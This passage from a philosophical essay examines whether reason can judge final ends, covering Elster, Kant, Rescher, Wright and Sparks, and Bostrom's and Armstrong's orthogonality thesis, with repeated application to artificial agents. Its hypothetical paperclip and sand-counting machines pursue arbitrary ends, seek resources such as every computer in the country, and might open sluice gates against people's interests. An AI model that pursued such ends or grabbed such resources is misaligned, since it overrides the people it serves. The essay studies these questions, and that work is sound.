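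The fox may not be a good model even for people. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, a dancer whose knee gives out might gradually come to care more about teaching than about performing. Even if she never decided to change, and would not have changed if her knee had held, it would be strange to call her love of teaching irrational. If Bruckner is right, Elster needs to explain what is wrong with the fox's desire beyond the fact that it adapted.

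Even if Elster could define autonomy, his departure from instrumentalism would be limited. He could call a consistent final end irrational, but only because of how the agent acquired it. Someone who autonomously came to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would meet his standard, since he does not require rational desires to be good.

### Ends that come from training

Elster developed these ideas to understand people, and it is not obvious how to apply them to an artificial agent. Suppose the paperclip agent got its end through training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a network so that its outputs score better on some measure. The agent did not choose to value paperclips, but people don't choose all their ends either, because choosing requires already caring about something. If an unchosen origin ruled out autonomy, human desires would not be autonomous, including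 the Buddhist's desire to want only what she can have.

Elster's contrast between blind causes and deliberate planning doesn't settle the matter. The developers may have planned the agent's end carefully, in which case its origin was not blind, but the agent did none of the planning. A human parallel might be an employee whose firm spent years getting her to love unpaid overtime. Her desire seems suspect partly because the firm wore down her concern for other things, such as her evenings. A network that had no ends before training had no such concerns to lose. The parallel is closer if developers retrain an agent that already has ends.

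Elster's formal criteria are easier to apply, and the paperclip agent does well on them. Suppose the factory withdraws plan 2. The agent still prefers 200 paperclips to 90, and would like a million even more. So it wants something it can't have, and losing an option hasn't reversed any of its preferences. An agent more like the fox would have stopped caring about the extra paperclips once it couldn't make them.

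Training might produce a system more like the fox. A system rewarded only for outcomes it achieves gets no reward for those that stay out of reach throughout training, so it might end up indifferent to them. Researchers could make such an outcome available later and see whether the system pursues it. If it didn't, they would still have to find out whether it was indifferent or unskilled.

None of these ways of judging autonomy depends on whether the agent's end is medicine or paperclips. If developers trained the dose agent and the paperclip agent by the same method, and both held to their preferences equally firmly when their options changed, Elster would have to call both agents' ends autonomous or neither.

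## Kant's view that reason also judges ends

Like Elster, Kant holds that reason provides conditional guidance about means, but he thinks it also provides a categorical imperative, a directive that applies whatever a person wants. Someone can therefore reason perfectly about means and still pursue an end that is contrary to reason.

Kant writes in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. For example, a river runs downhill because of gravity, while a farmer digs a drainage channel partly because she knows that water runs downhill. Kant calls this capacity to act on principles the will, and he identifies it with practical reason.

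Kant thinks imperatives apply only to wills that can fall short of reason. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would always do what reason recognises as good, so "ought" would not apply to it. People have inclinations that can conflict with reason, so for them the same laws take the form of commands.

### Skill and prudence

Imperatives of skill tell people how to achieve ends they may or may not have. Kant writes that "whether the end is rational and good is not the question here". He compares a physician who wants to make a patient thoroughly healthy with a poisoner who wants to be certain of killing him. Their precepts have equal worth as precepts of skill, because each serves its purpose perfectly.

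Kant himself separates skill from the goodness of ends. He says early in the *Groundwork* that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. He also complains that parents teach children as many skills as they can, because they can't know which ends a child will later have, but commonly neglect the child's judgement about which ends are worth having. The complaint would make little sense if learning skills also taught children to judge ends well.

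Imperatives of prudence concern one's own happiness, an end that Kant thinks every dependent rational being has by natural necessity. They are still conditional, because they prescribe actions only as means to happiness. They are also vague, because people would have to be omniscient to know with certainty what would make them happy. Someone who wants wealth may get envy and worry along with it, and someone who wants a long life may find it miserable. Kant concludes that these imperatives are only advice, such as to be frugal and watch one's diet, which experience shows to work on average.

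Both kinds of conditional imperative rest on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his power, insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Kant calls this principle analytic, meaning that it follows from the concept of willing an end. If I will something as my own effect, I already think of myself as causing it, and so as using means. That concept doesn't identify the means, though. I need geometry to learn that bisecting a line properly requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. But if I know this and fully will to bisect the line, I also will to draw the arcs.

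For Kant, willing an end takes more than wishing for it. Someone who would love to speak Portuguese but never opens a book merely wishes to speak it. With the clause about reason's influence, Kant also allows for people who will an end but fail to will the means. Kant, unlike Hume, can therefore fault Broome's singing hotel guest, because reason lacks decisive influence on what the guest does.

A person can escape any conditional imperative by giving up the end. If the poisoner loses interest in killing, he no longer needs to measure the dose. But Kant thinks the requirement not to kill applies to the poisoner whether or not he cares about it.

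### The universal-law test

We can't know what a conditional imperative requires until we know the end it serves. A categorical imperative doesn't depend on any particular end, and Kant argues that we can work out its content from this alone. It can require only that a person's maxim, the principle on which they act, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. The test is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law.

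Kant applies his universal law test to a man who needs money. The man knows that he can't repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money and promise repayment, knowing he will never repay. If everyone in need acted this way, as if by a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as empty pretence. The man could not get his loan by promising, so he cannot consistently will both his maxim and its universal adoption.

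According to Kant, the man's fault is that he relies on a practice of honest promising while exempting himself from it. Kant is not predicting that one lie will destroy credit, and he grants that lying might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life. He thinks this kind of exemption is typical of wrongdoing. When we do wrong, we usually want everyone else to keep following the rule while we make an exception for ourselves.

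Other maxims fail in a different way. A prosperous man decides never to harm or help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this. But Kant argues that the man cannot will that everyone do so, because he may one day need help and would have deprived himself of any hope of it.

In both examples, the man's policy for pursuing his final end fails the test. There is nothing wrong with the end itself, which might simply be a comfortable life. So it is unclear how much we can learn about final ends from the test.

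### Humanity as an end in itself

Kant's second formula deals with ends more directly. He argues that the ends people choose at their own discretion have worth only in relation to their desires, so these ends can support only conditional imperatives. A categorical imperative would need something of absolute worth, and he proposes that rational nature has it. Each person necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. Kant concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means.

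Allen Wood, in a note to his translation of Kant, explains that "humanity" here means the capacity to set ends, choose means to them and organise them into a whole, not membership of the human species.

The lying promise fails again, for a more intuitive reason. The lender can't share the borrower's purpose, because he would refuse to lend if he knew it. An honest borrower also uses the lender as a means, but in an arrangement the lender can accept.

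Kant describes humanity as the supreme limiting condition on all our other ends. A limit rules out some ends without determining which of the remaining ones people should adopt. The poisoner may not aim at his victim's death, but he may take up beekeeping or music instead.

A limit on means can also count against ends that look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to improve a college's policy. The change requires unanimous approval, which he could get only by killing an old don who resists any change. If he may not kill the don, and whoever wills an end must will the necessary means, he has to give up on improving the policy, at least until the don retires, even if there is nothing wrong with the improvement itself.

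Kant also thinks reason supplies some ends. He argues that because other people are ends in themselves, we must adopt their ends as our own as far as possible, not merely leave them alone. He also thinks people should develop their own talents. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he adds that the moral law leads us to take as our final end the highest good possible in the world, by which he means happiness in proportion to people's worthiness to be happy. These ends are very general, so someone who has adopted the happiness of others still has to decide whether to spend Saturday driving a neighbour to hospital or teaching children chess.

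To refute Hume on ends, Kant needs only to show that reason rules some out. But at this stage of the *Groundwork*, he says he has explained what a categorical imperative would require and has not yet proved that there is one. He leaves that proof for the book's last section. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the most defensible parts of his argument rest on the claim that any practical point of view we could recognise as such presupposes the autonomy of our wills. The entry adds that this claim is unlikely to impress a true sceptic.

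### Whether the universal-law test is empty

A standard objection, usually credited to Hegel, is that the universal-law test is too empty to rule much out. A man might make it his maxim to count grains of sand on the beach whenever he has a free afternoon. A world in which everyone did this is possible, and he could will it, so his maxim passes the test.

Perhaps it should, since he is doing no harm. The madman who wants to start a nuclear war is more troubling. His maxim is to start one as soon as he can. If everyone had this maxim, the first person to reach a button would end the world, and all the others would get what they wanted. Universal adoption of the maxim therefore makes his success more likely, whereas universal promise-breaking defeats the liar's purpose. He also wouldn't be depriving himself of help he might need later, because he doesn't want there to be a later. Kant could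 reply that a rational being necessarily wills the development of its talents, as he says about a man who prefers idleness. But that is a claim about what rational beings must want, which goes well beyond consistency.

The test also seems to exclude things it shouldn't. A commuter leaves home at six because the roads are empty then. If everyone left at six, the roads would be full, so her plan defeats itself when universalised, much as the lying promise does. A Kantian can reply, fairly convincingly, that this misdescribes her maxim, which is really something like "travel when the roads are quiet". If everyone tried to do that, the traffic would spread out. But this reply requires us to identify the principle a person is really acting on, and this is often hard.

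Wood's note suggests a better reply, which concedes part of the charge of emptiness. Wood thinks universalisability can rule out particular maxims but cannot establish any positive duty except the duty to help others. Kant can derive that duty because every rational being supposedly pursues its own happiness and so wants other people's help. Wood counts fifteen other ethical duties in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, and Kant derives all of them from the formula of humanity.

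That formula excludes the madman's end, since he would destroy millions of people for a purpose they could not share. So the reply shows that Kant's ethics as a whole is not empty. But it depends mostly on the claim that rational nature has absolute worth. Hume would deny this claim, and Kant himself introduces part of the argument for it as a postulate. The formula also gives us little reason to object to the man on the beach, unless his counting makes him neglect his talents or other people, because Kant's ethics is better at showing that an end is wrong than that it is pointless.

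### Whether the argument reaches artificial agents

Kant does not restrict his argument to human beings. He says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, and that we must derive moral laws from the concept of a rational being in general, without relying on facts about human nature. So he could not exempt a machine just for being made of silicon. But imperatives apply only to beings with a will, and whether a machine has one depends on how it works.

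Suppose first that an artificial agent is only an optimiser, like the paperclip agent that picks whichever plan has the highest expected utility. In the *Religion*, Kant distinguishes practical reason that serves other incentives from reason that is "practical of itself" and dictates laws unconditionally. Only the second kind enables a being to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive. The optimiser has at most the first kind, even if it represents laws of nature in great detail and chooses its actions accordingly, which sounds a little like acting on the representation of laws. It could have all the skill of both the physician and the poisoner, and Kant's theory would give us no reason to expect it to stop making paperclips.

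The optimiser would not be violating a categorical imperative either, since it has no will for the imperative to bind, though the people who built it might be. Even the duty to help others would be difficult to extend to it, because the argument for that duty assumes a being that wants to be happy and may need help. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly distinguishes the agency relevant to capability from moral autonomy in Kant's sense, and argues that systems with only that kind of agency are less likely to converge on moral behaviour by themselves.

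Developers could still apply Kant's test on such a machine's behalf. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems lack free will and autonomy but argues that the universal-law formula could guide what they do. Transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would stand in for human judgement by picking out the morally relevant facts when forming a maxim. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns the same formula into a system of logic that evaluates actions together with their purposes. The paper claims that this system needs people to encode less moral intuition than other approaches do.

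Both proposals rely on the formula that the emptiness objection targets. Sanwoolu chooses it partly because the other formulas require a rational will, and assumes that nothing is lost because all the formulas give the same results. If Wood is right about where most duties come from, the choice may lose a good deal, including the clearest reason to reject the madman's end. Even a perfect version of the test would constrain the machine only because engineers had chosen to build it in, and they could leave it out and keep the machine's skill at planning.

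If an artificial agent had a will in Kant's full sense, the moral law would bind it, and it would be wrong for us to treat it merely as a means. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with those values voluntarily, whether or not its designers want it to.

Kant's own account doesn't support that prediction. *Against Coercion* notes that moral laws, unlike physical laws, can be broken, so it needs a further premise to get from what an agent ought to do to what it will do. That premise could be that moral insight brings moral motivation. Kant accepts something like this, since he holds that the moral law is in itself an incentive for a free will. But he thinks people can rank that incentive below others. They may be too weak to act on principles they have sincerely adopted, or they may adopt maxims that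 put self-love first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* notes that people who tend to do this can still accept morality, so long as it doesn't get in the way of what they want.

Unlike the optimiser, an artificial agent with such a will would therefore have some motive to give up a wicked end, but it might keep the end anyway. Kant holds, partly on the evidence of history, that humans as a species tend to rank morality second. He has no comparable evidence about machines, so an artificial will might be more reliable than ours or worse.

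## Rescher's view that rationality requires appropriate ends

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher, bases his limits on ends on what people need in order to live well, whereas Kant based his on what any rational being must will. Rescher defines rationality as the intelligent pursuit of appropriate ends. According to *Rescher's Comprehensive Theory of Rationality* (Sate and Sate, 2025), he thinks it is as foolish to use clever means for unsuitable ends as to pursue worthwhile ends by means that don't work. For example, a man who spends ten years scheming to get his name onto every bench in the park is pursuing an unsuitable end, while a woman who treats her son's pneumonia with lavender has a worthwhile end but is using means that don't work.

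Rescher divides rationality into three parts. Cognitive rationality concerns what to believe, evaluative rationality what to value, and practical rationality what to do. Suppose a couple are thinking of moving to the coast. They have to decide whether the sea air would help the husband's asthma, whether living near their grandchildren matters more than keeping the garden, and whether to sell the house now or rent it out for a year. They can't answer the last question well without answering the other two.

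Rescher asks only that people make the best estimate they can in their circumstances, whether of a belief's truth, a thing's worth or an action's effectiveness. So a rational person can be wrong about what is worth having, just as she can be wrong about asthma.

### The argument against Hume

In the chapter *Hume and Rationality* (2023), Rescher argues that Hume found nothing contrary to reason in preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger only because he limited reason to drawing inferences from unevaluated premises. If a man believes that his kettle is listening to him and infers that he should whisper secrets in the kitchen, his inference is sensible, but we would hardly call him reasonable. Rescher thinks an end can be a bad starting point in a similar way. He calls Hume's restriction incoherent because there is no good reason to care about the form of someone's reasoning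 and ignore its substance.

Rescher therefore distinguishes deliberation about whether a means suits a given end, which depends on information, from deliberation about whether the end is worth pursuing, which depends on value. He denies that facts alone can settle whether an end is worth pursuing. Deliberation about value can show that a preference is absurd if the preference wantonly violates our nature, impairs our being or diminishes our opportunities. The preference for the world's destruction seems absurd on all three grounds, since anyone who got their way would die and lose every opportunity.

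This argument is a little unfair to Hume, who does let reason evaluate premises that are beliefs, since experience can show that kettles hear nothing. He exempts passions because he thinks they don't represent anything and so can't be mistaken. To answer him, Rescher has to show that ends have a worth people can be mistaken about, but he assumes this when he calls evaluation a second kind of reasoning.

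In *Racionalidad y valores*, Naranjo Gálvez (2004) sets out two further arguments from Rescher's book. The first is that if our ends come from passions alone, human action is ultimately irrational and we live blindly. The second answers a follower of Hume who might say that a well-educated feeling of benevolence is a reliable guide. Rescher replies that benevolence is as blind as any other passion until someone evaluates it. He has a point, since a kind person who always helps whoever cries loudest might do well to ask whether that is a good way to choose whom to help. But Hume can say that she is correcting one passion with a calmer one. He can also deny that his view makes action irrational, since ends that reason can't assess aren't contrary to reason.

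Rescher also argues against the idea that rationality consists in maximising utility. He denies that an unexamined preference is by itself a reason to act. He doubts that people can measure all goods on one scale, because each good meets needs that others can't. For example, more money doesn't give a lonely person the companionship that a friend does.

Elster could accept most of this, since he doesn't claim that utility numbers justify the preferences they represent. The remaining dispute is whether rationality includes anything beyond advice about means.

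### Wants and real interests

Rescher determines which ends are appropriate by distinguishing mere wants from real interests. A man at a party may want a third whisky even though his real interest is in driving home safely.

This case is easy because the man presumably wants to get home too, but Rescher makes a stronger claim. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Henry Sidgwick, that what is good for a person is whatever they would choose if they had all the relevant information about themselves and the consequences. According to Naranjo Gálvez, he thinks a person can learn from information what to do if they prefer something, but not whether they should prefer it. The pensioner with his number plates might know everything about his hobby and still need to ask whether he should spend his evenings on it.

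Rescher's test for a real interest is whether other rational agents would share it. Everyone has an interest in health, adequate resources and human company. Some interests belong to roles, such as a customer's interest in the quality of what she buys. Even a very personal interest can meet this test. If John loves Mary, he has a real interest in getting her attention, because anyone has an interest in getting the attention of someone they love.

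The example of John and Mary shows that the test is too easy to pass. Anyone who loves counting sand has an interest in getting to a beach. We could make almost any whim universal by choosing a suitable description, much as we could make a maxim pass or fail Kant's test by describing it differently.

Rescher therefore needs a further standard, and he finds it in human flourishing. People can't flourish without certain goods. He thinks human nature gives us flourishing as an end, so we don't deliberate about whether to adopt it.

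An instrumentalist can say that Rescher has only renamed a very general desire, the desire to live well. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, describe Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships and other interests. His behaviour fits his preferences perfectly, but on the Aristotelian model, which they contrast with the economic one, his end is flawed because it destroys his wellbeing. Rescher would presumably agree. But most people want to live well more than they want money, so when we tell Ebenezer that hoarding is bad for him, we may just be advising him on the means to something he wants. The instrumentalist says the advice doesn't apply to him if he doesn't want to live well.

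Rescher can reply that a need is not a desire. A tomato plant needs water without wanting anything, and a diabetic who would like to stop taking insulin still needs it. *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* even reverses the instrumentalist's order of explanation by defining wanting as lacking something one needs, and deriving a thing's needs from what it is to be a good thing of its kind.

I think this is a good answer to the charge of renaming, but Rescher still has the harder task of explaining why it is irrational for Ebenezer to neglect his interests, and not just bad for him, if those interests don't depend on anything he wants. An instrumentalist can agree that Ebenezer needs friends as a plant needs water, and still see no mistake in his reasoning.

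Naranjo Gálvez finds Rescher's answer circular. Reason approves the ends that all rational agents could share, these are the ends that human nature requires, and human nature requires above all that people develop their reason. To avoid this circularity, she turns to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people clarify what they value in dialogue with others and never reach a final answer. This gives up Rescher's universality, because the values people clarify in this way are their own and not necessarily everyone's. It's also unclear how much Taylor's account would help with Ebenezer, who might talk only to other misers.

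### Siegel on the justification of rationality

A similar circle appears when Rescher tries to justify rationality as a whole. He asks why people should do what seems best supported by reasons, given that their information is incomplete and may mislead them. His answer, which Siegel (1992), in *Rescher on the Justification of Rationality*, examines, has three steps:

1. We want and need answers that make the best use of the available information.
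2. Following the usual standards of rational inquiry is the best available way to get them.
3. So we should follow those standards.

For this sort of reason, a hiker in fog should follow her compass. It might be faulty, but it gives her a better chance than guessing.

A sceptic will object that Rescher is telling people to be rational because it is the rational thing to do. Rescher admits that the argument is circular but calls the circle virtuous, because it shows how the parts of rationality support one another. He also points out that someone who asks why she should be rational is asking for a reason, so it would be odd for her to object to being given one.

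Siegel thinks this justification works, but he thinks Rescher misdescribes it. Rescher calls it pragmatic and insists that a defence of rationality must go outside "the whole cognitive/theoretical sphere" to the conditions of effective action. Siegel thinks the argument succeeds because a sceptic who seriously asks for a reason has already granted that reasons can count. He considers this a purely theoretical point, unrelated to effective action. Siegel also accuses Rescher of contradicting himself, since Rescher says elsewhere that rationality can't be subject to any external authority.

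Rescher could probably escape the contradiction. On his view, practical reasoning is separate from theoretical reasoning but still part of reason, so he can appeal to effective action without appealing to an authority outside reason. But this doesn't answer Siegel's main criticism, because someone who doubts that reasons count at all won't be persuaded by the claim that following them tends to work.

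Even if Rescher's justification succeeds, it doesn't help him much against Hume on ends. An instrumentalist who asks why she should be rational also grants that reasons can count, but she thinks they are all reasons for beliefs and for means. An agent that never asks the question hasn't granted even that reasons can count. Rescher's pragmatic version starts from an objective he calls inherently appropriate, so it assumes that ends can be appropriate.

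### What a sand-counting machine needs

Rescher may not have meant his theory to cover machines. Sate and Sate report that he thinks rationality requires a will as well as intelligence, and that machines and animals don't have it. But they also report that he thinks rationality would connect us with any reasoning beings elsewhere in the universe, so his theory should cover a machine with a will.

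Suppose engineers build a machine to count the grains of sand on a beach, and it pursues the count as an end in itself. Rescher judges people's ends by whether they serve human flourishing, but the machine is not human, so we have to decide what its nature is to judge whether its end is appropriate.

We might say that the machine is by nature a sand counter. It would then need electricity, a camera, a lot of memory and undisturbed sand, and it would have a real interest in keeping people from moving the sand. Counting would be exactly what it ought to do, and taking up poetry instead would violate its nature. The standard was supposed to show that some ends are absurd, but here any end the engineers chose would meet it.

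We might instead say that the machine is by nature a rational being and flourishes by developing its reason. Then a life of counting might be too narrow for it, as hoarding is for Ebenezer. But it could develop its reason considerably by studying optics, tides and coastal engineering, all of which would help it count. If it gave up counting, it might take up pure mathematics and want every computer in the country for that. It could develop its own reason without caring what happens to ours.

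We can't choose between these descriptions by examining the machine more closely, because both fit the same circuits and behaviour. With people, the choice seems less urgent, since most of us agree roughly on what a human life needs. Rescher's list of real interests relies on that agreement, and items on it such as health and human company have little relevance to a machine that can't fall ill and has never been lonely.

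We could also call the machine's end inappropriate because people have better uses for a beach. That is sensible, and a good reason not to build the machine. But the judgment is then based on human interests rather than the agent's own nature and needs, so it doesn't show that the machine has failed by its own standards.

### Building good ends into the word "intelligent"

Rescher keeps intelligence separate from good ends, since he thinks intelligence is necessary for rationality but not sufficient. Wright and Sparks, the philosophers who described Ebenezer, include good ends in intelligence itself. In their 2023 conference paper, *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, they claim that a machine that doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is and however well it satisfies human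 preferences.

Wright and Sparks criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell himself objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He argues that it is very hard to specify an objective without leaving something out, and proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out. Wright and Sparks welcome this but think he should go further, since people sometimes want things that aren't good. They want machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good.

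Suppose two engineers inspect the sand counter. One uses "intelligent" in Bostrom's narrow sense, and the other follows Wright and Sparks. They agree that the machine can count ten million grains a day, has detected that high tides slow it down, and could work out how to open the sluice gates upstream. Only the first engineer calls it intelligent, but both should make the same predictions about the gates, and the second has as much reason as the first to lock them.

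The same two authors use a narrow definition in *Human-Centered AI*, where they describe an artificial general intelligence as an AI that can find adequate means to almost any given objective. They then ask what objective we should give it. On their stricter definition, a machine that pursued a bad objective we gave it wouldn't be intelligent, but we would still need a word for what it could do.

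A definition can also settle the question too quickly in the instrumentalist's favour. *Choosing Ends* (2008) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1954 that "reason" means choosing the right means to an end and has nothing to do with choosing ends. If that is what the word means, Rescher is wrong by definition, but we still don't know whether Ebenezer is making a mistake.

Wright and Sparks could reply that they are recommending a goal for research, since they say that building machines that are merely good at finding means isn't necessarily progress in AI. Their proposal could then make a practical difference. An assistant built on the economic model would help Ebenezer get richer once it was sure he preferred this, whereas one built on the Aristotelian model would not. But the assistants would behave differently because their designers had built them differently. A designer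 who wanted the second kind would still have to work out how to make a machine recognise good reasons and act on them, and calling the first kind unintelligent doesn't help with that.

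## Bostrom's argument that intelligence and final goals are independent

Unlike Wright and Sparks, Bostrom leaves good ends out of his definition of intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will*, so the word means roughly the same as capability. He uses this narrow sense because he wants to predict what different systems would do. A machine could fail every test of prudence and morality and still be powerful enough to change the world.

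Bostrom starts by warning against treating human minds as typical. He thinks Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, would be close together in the space of all possible minds because their brains had the same layers and types of neuron, even though their personalities seem vastly different. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

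These examples show how strange a mind's ends could be, but not that a mind with such ends could be highly capable. Bostrom supports that further claim with a brief argument that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, the paperclip agent and the dose agent could use the same predictions to choose between plans for a factory.

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, where more or less every point corresponds to a possible agent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people cite this picture as if it were an argument, when it only illustrates the conclusion. The graph is also slightly odd because final goals have no natural order that would place counting sand above or below calculating pi.

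### The exceptions

Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system, such as a thermostat, might not have enough memory for complicated ends. A system also needs processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, to use an end in its decisions. Finally, a mind that wants to be stupid could lose its intelligence if it were able to modify itself.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes all ends that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes ends that are too complex to use, because an agent can't get much done if it takes twenty years to check what its goal is.

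None of these exceptions rules out a very capable agent with a simple and terrible end. Limits on memory and processing only keep weak systems from having complicated ends. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple end, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

### What the thesis takes from Hume

A critic might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe, for instance, that torture is wrong, and that such beliefs would motivate it whatever it had wanted before. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate an agent without a desire. But philosophers still dispute Hume's theory of motivation, and Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

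First, the agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Suppose a gambler believes that he should go home to his children, which gives him some motive to leave the casino. He stays because he wants even more to win back his losses. This fallback works if moral beliefs only compete with desires, but not if they remove them, as Hume's longing for a fruit disappears when he learns that it tastes bad. Someone who thinks moral insight removes desires in this way will not accept that an agent could always have a desire strong enough to override it.

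Second, an agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate, however intelligent it becomes. This seems the best of the three fallbacks. A machine that negotiates with people has to predict what will outrage them, so it needs to know what they consider wrong. But an anthropologist can learn which foods a village forbids without coming to believe that anyone should avoid them. A critic would have to explain why a machine couldn't learn all of morality in the same way.

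Third, someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Natural selection is a rough analogy, since it produces eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. A theory about how beliefs motivate people might not apply to such a system. But Bostrom adds that this would save the thesis only if someone could build the system to pursue any given end. That condition is close to the thesis itself, so this fallback removes an objection but adds little support.

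*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Bostrom's arguments here all have the form "one could believe X", where X might be false. That description is correct, and it matters for judging how likely the thesis is. But it's less of a problem for Bostrom's purpose of showing that people who reject Hume can still accept the thesis.

Bostrom argues similarly about moral facts. Even if anyone who fully comprehends these facts is necessarily moved to act on them, an agent might be an excellent planner and lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. By contrast, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, thinks the thesis flatly contradicts the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate every being that has it. A defender of that view could say, much as Bostrom suggests, that a machine devoted to paperclips doesn't truly understand what is right.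 But Yudkowsky points out that the machine might predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about right and wrong. If so, whatever understanding it lacked would make no difference to its predictions, and it would be no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Bostrom uses Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays as an example of an agent who may be irrational without being unintelligent. The man would book a very painful operation for next Tuesday to avoid a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him once Tuesday arrives.

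He makes no factual mistake. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit considers him irrational for preferring the worse of two pains just because it will fall on a Tuesday, which doesn't count as a reason.

Some people think this attitude is too crazy to discuss. Parfit (1995), in *Interview Derek Parfit*, replies that it resembles our ordinary bias towards the near, but is more obviously arbitrary. Many people, for example, put off going to the dentist even though they know waiting will make the treatment worse. Parfit also imagines an intermediate case, a man who cares more about the next year than about any time after it. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven.

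A man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays needn't be a worse planner for it. Suppose he uses a program to book his medical appointments. It predicts how much each treatment will hurt, then multiplies the prediction by zero if the date is a Tuesday. The program needs a lot of information about surgery and recovery to predict well, and the multiplication removes none of it.

The philosopher Sharon Street has questioned whether the preference is irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her defence and argues against it. Street distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday, almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday.

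In Street's other version, the man, Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels detached from his pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so having his operations on Tuesdays begins to look quite sensible.

The 2009 post replies that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on how pain feels to him.

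In the post, Indy must then choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on Tuesday, with his usual detachment switched off, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

This seems right about Indy, but it doesn't refute a determined Humean. She could say that someone who calmly and consistently gives no weight to suffering on Tuesdays is very odd but makes no mistake. The intuition that he is irrational counts against her view, as it did in the scratched finger case, and she can resist it in the same way.

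How well each version of the man can plan matters more to Bostrom's argument. If his preferences change at midnight, then on Monday he has to stop himself from cancelling his plans on Tuesday, perhaps by paying a deposit he can't get back or asking a friend to hide the car keys. If he is consistently indifferent, he spends no effort restraining himself. So the man who knowingly accepts real suffering because it is Tuesday seems the most plainly irrational, but his indifference needn't interfere with his planning at all.

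### Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom acknowledges that he argues for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defends a narrower version at length, claiming that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final end, so long as the end is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

Armstrong opens with examples of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. These examples show that brilliance doesn't guarantee goodness in people, but a few famous scientists aren't a representative sample, so they don't establish that the two are unrelated.

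His first theoretical argument uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. We can pair any measurable end with such a signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever signal we give it. No computer could run AIXI, so the argument proves only that high intelligence and arbitrary ends are mathematically compatible. The range of ends is also limited, because, as Yudkowsky notes, the goals of AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can directly concern only its own sensory data. Someone who wanted it to create diamonds could reward it when a sensor registered diamonds, but a false reading would earn the same reward.

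To get closer to the real world, Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources that has to design an AI able to exist in our universe and accomplish some end, such as making paperclips. He thinks the result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with that end. This doesn't follow, because the best possible machine for the purpose might still be mediocre. If something prevented any physical agent from being both brilliant and devoted to paperclips, the designer couldn't build one either. The designer might also find that a machine devoted to something else would make more paperclips.

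Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some end for which a highly motivated society would fail to build an efficient agent, even with a million years and huge resources. They must also believe that no pattern of training or evolution could produce such an agent, and that the society couldn't pursue the end efficiently itself. Armstrong thinks the last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, because people will work hard at almost anything if the threat or reward is large enough.

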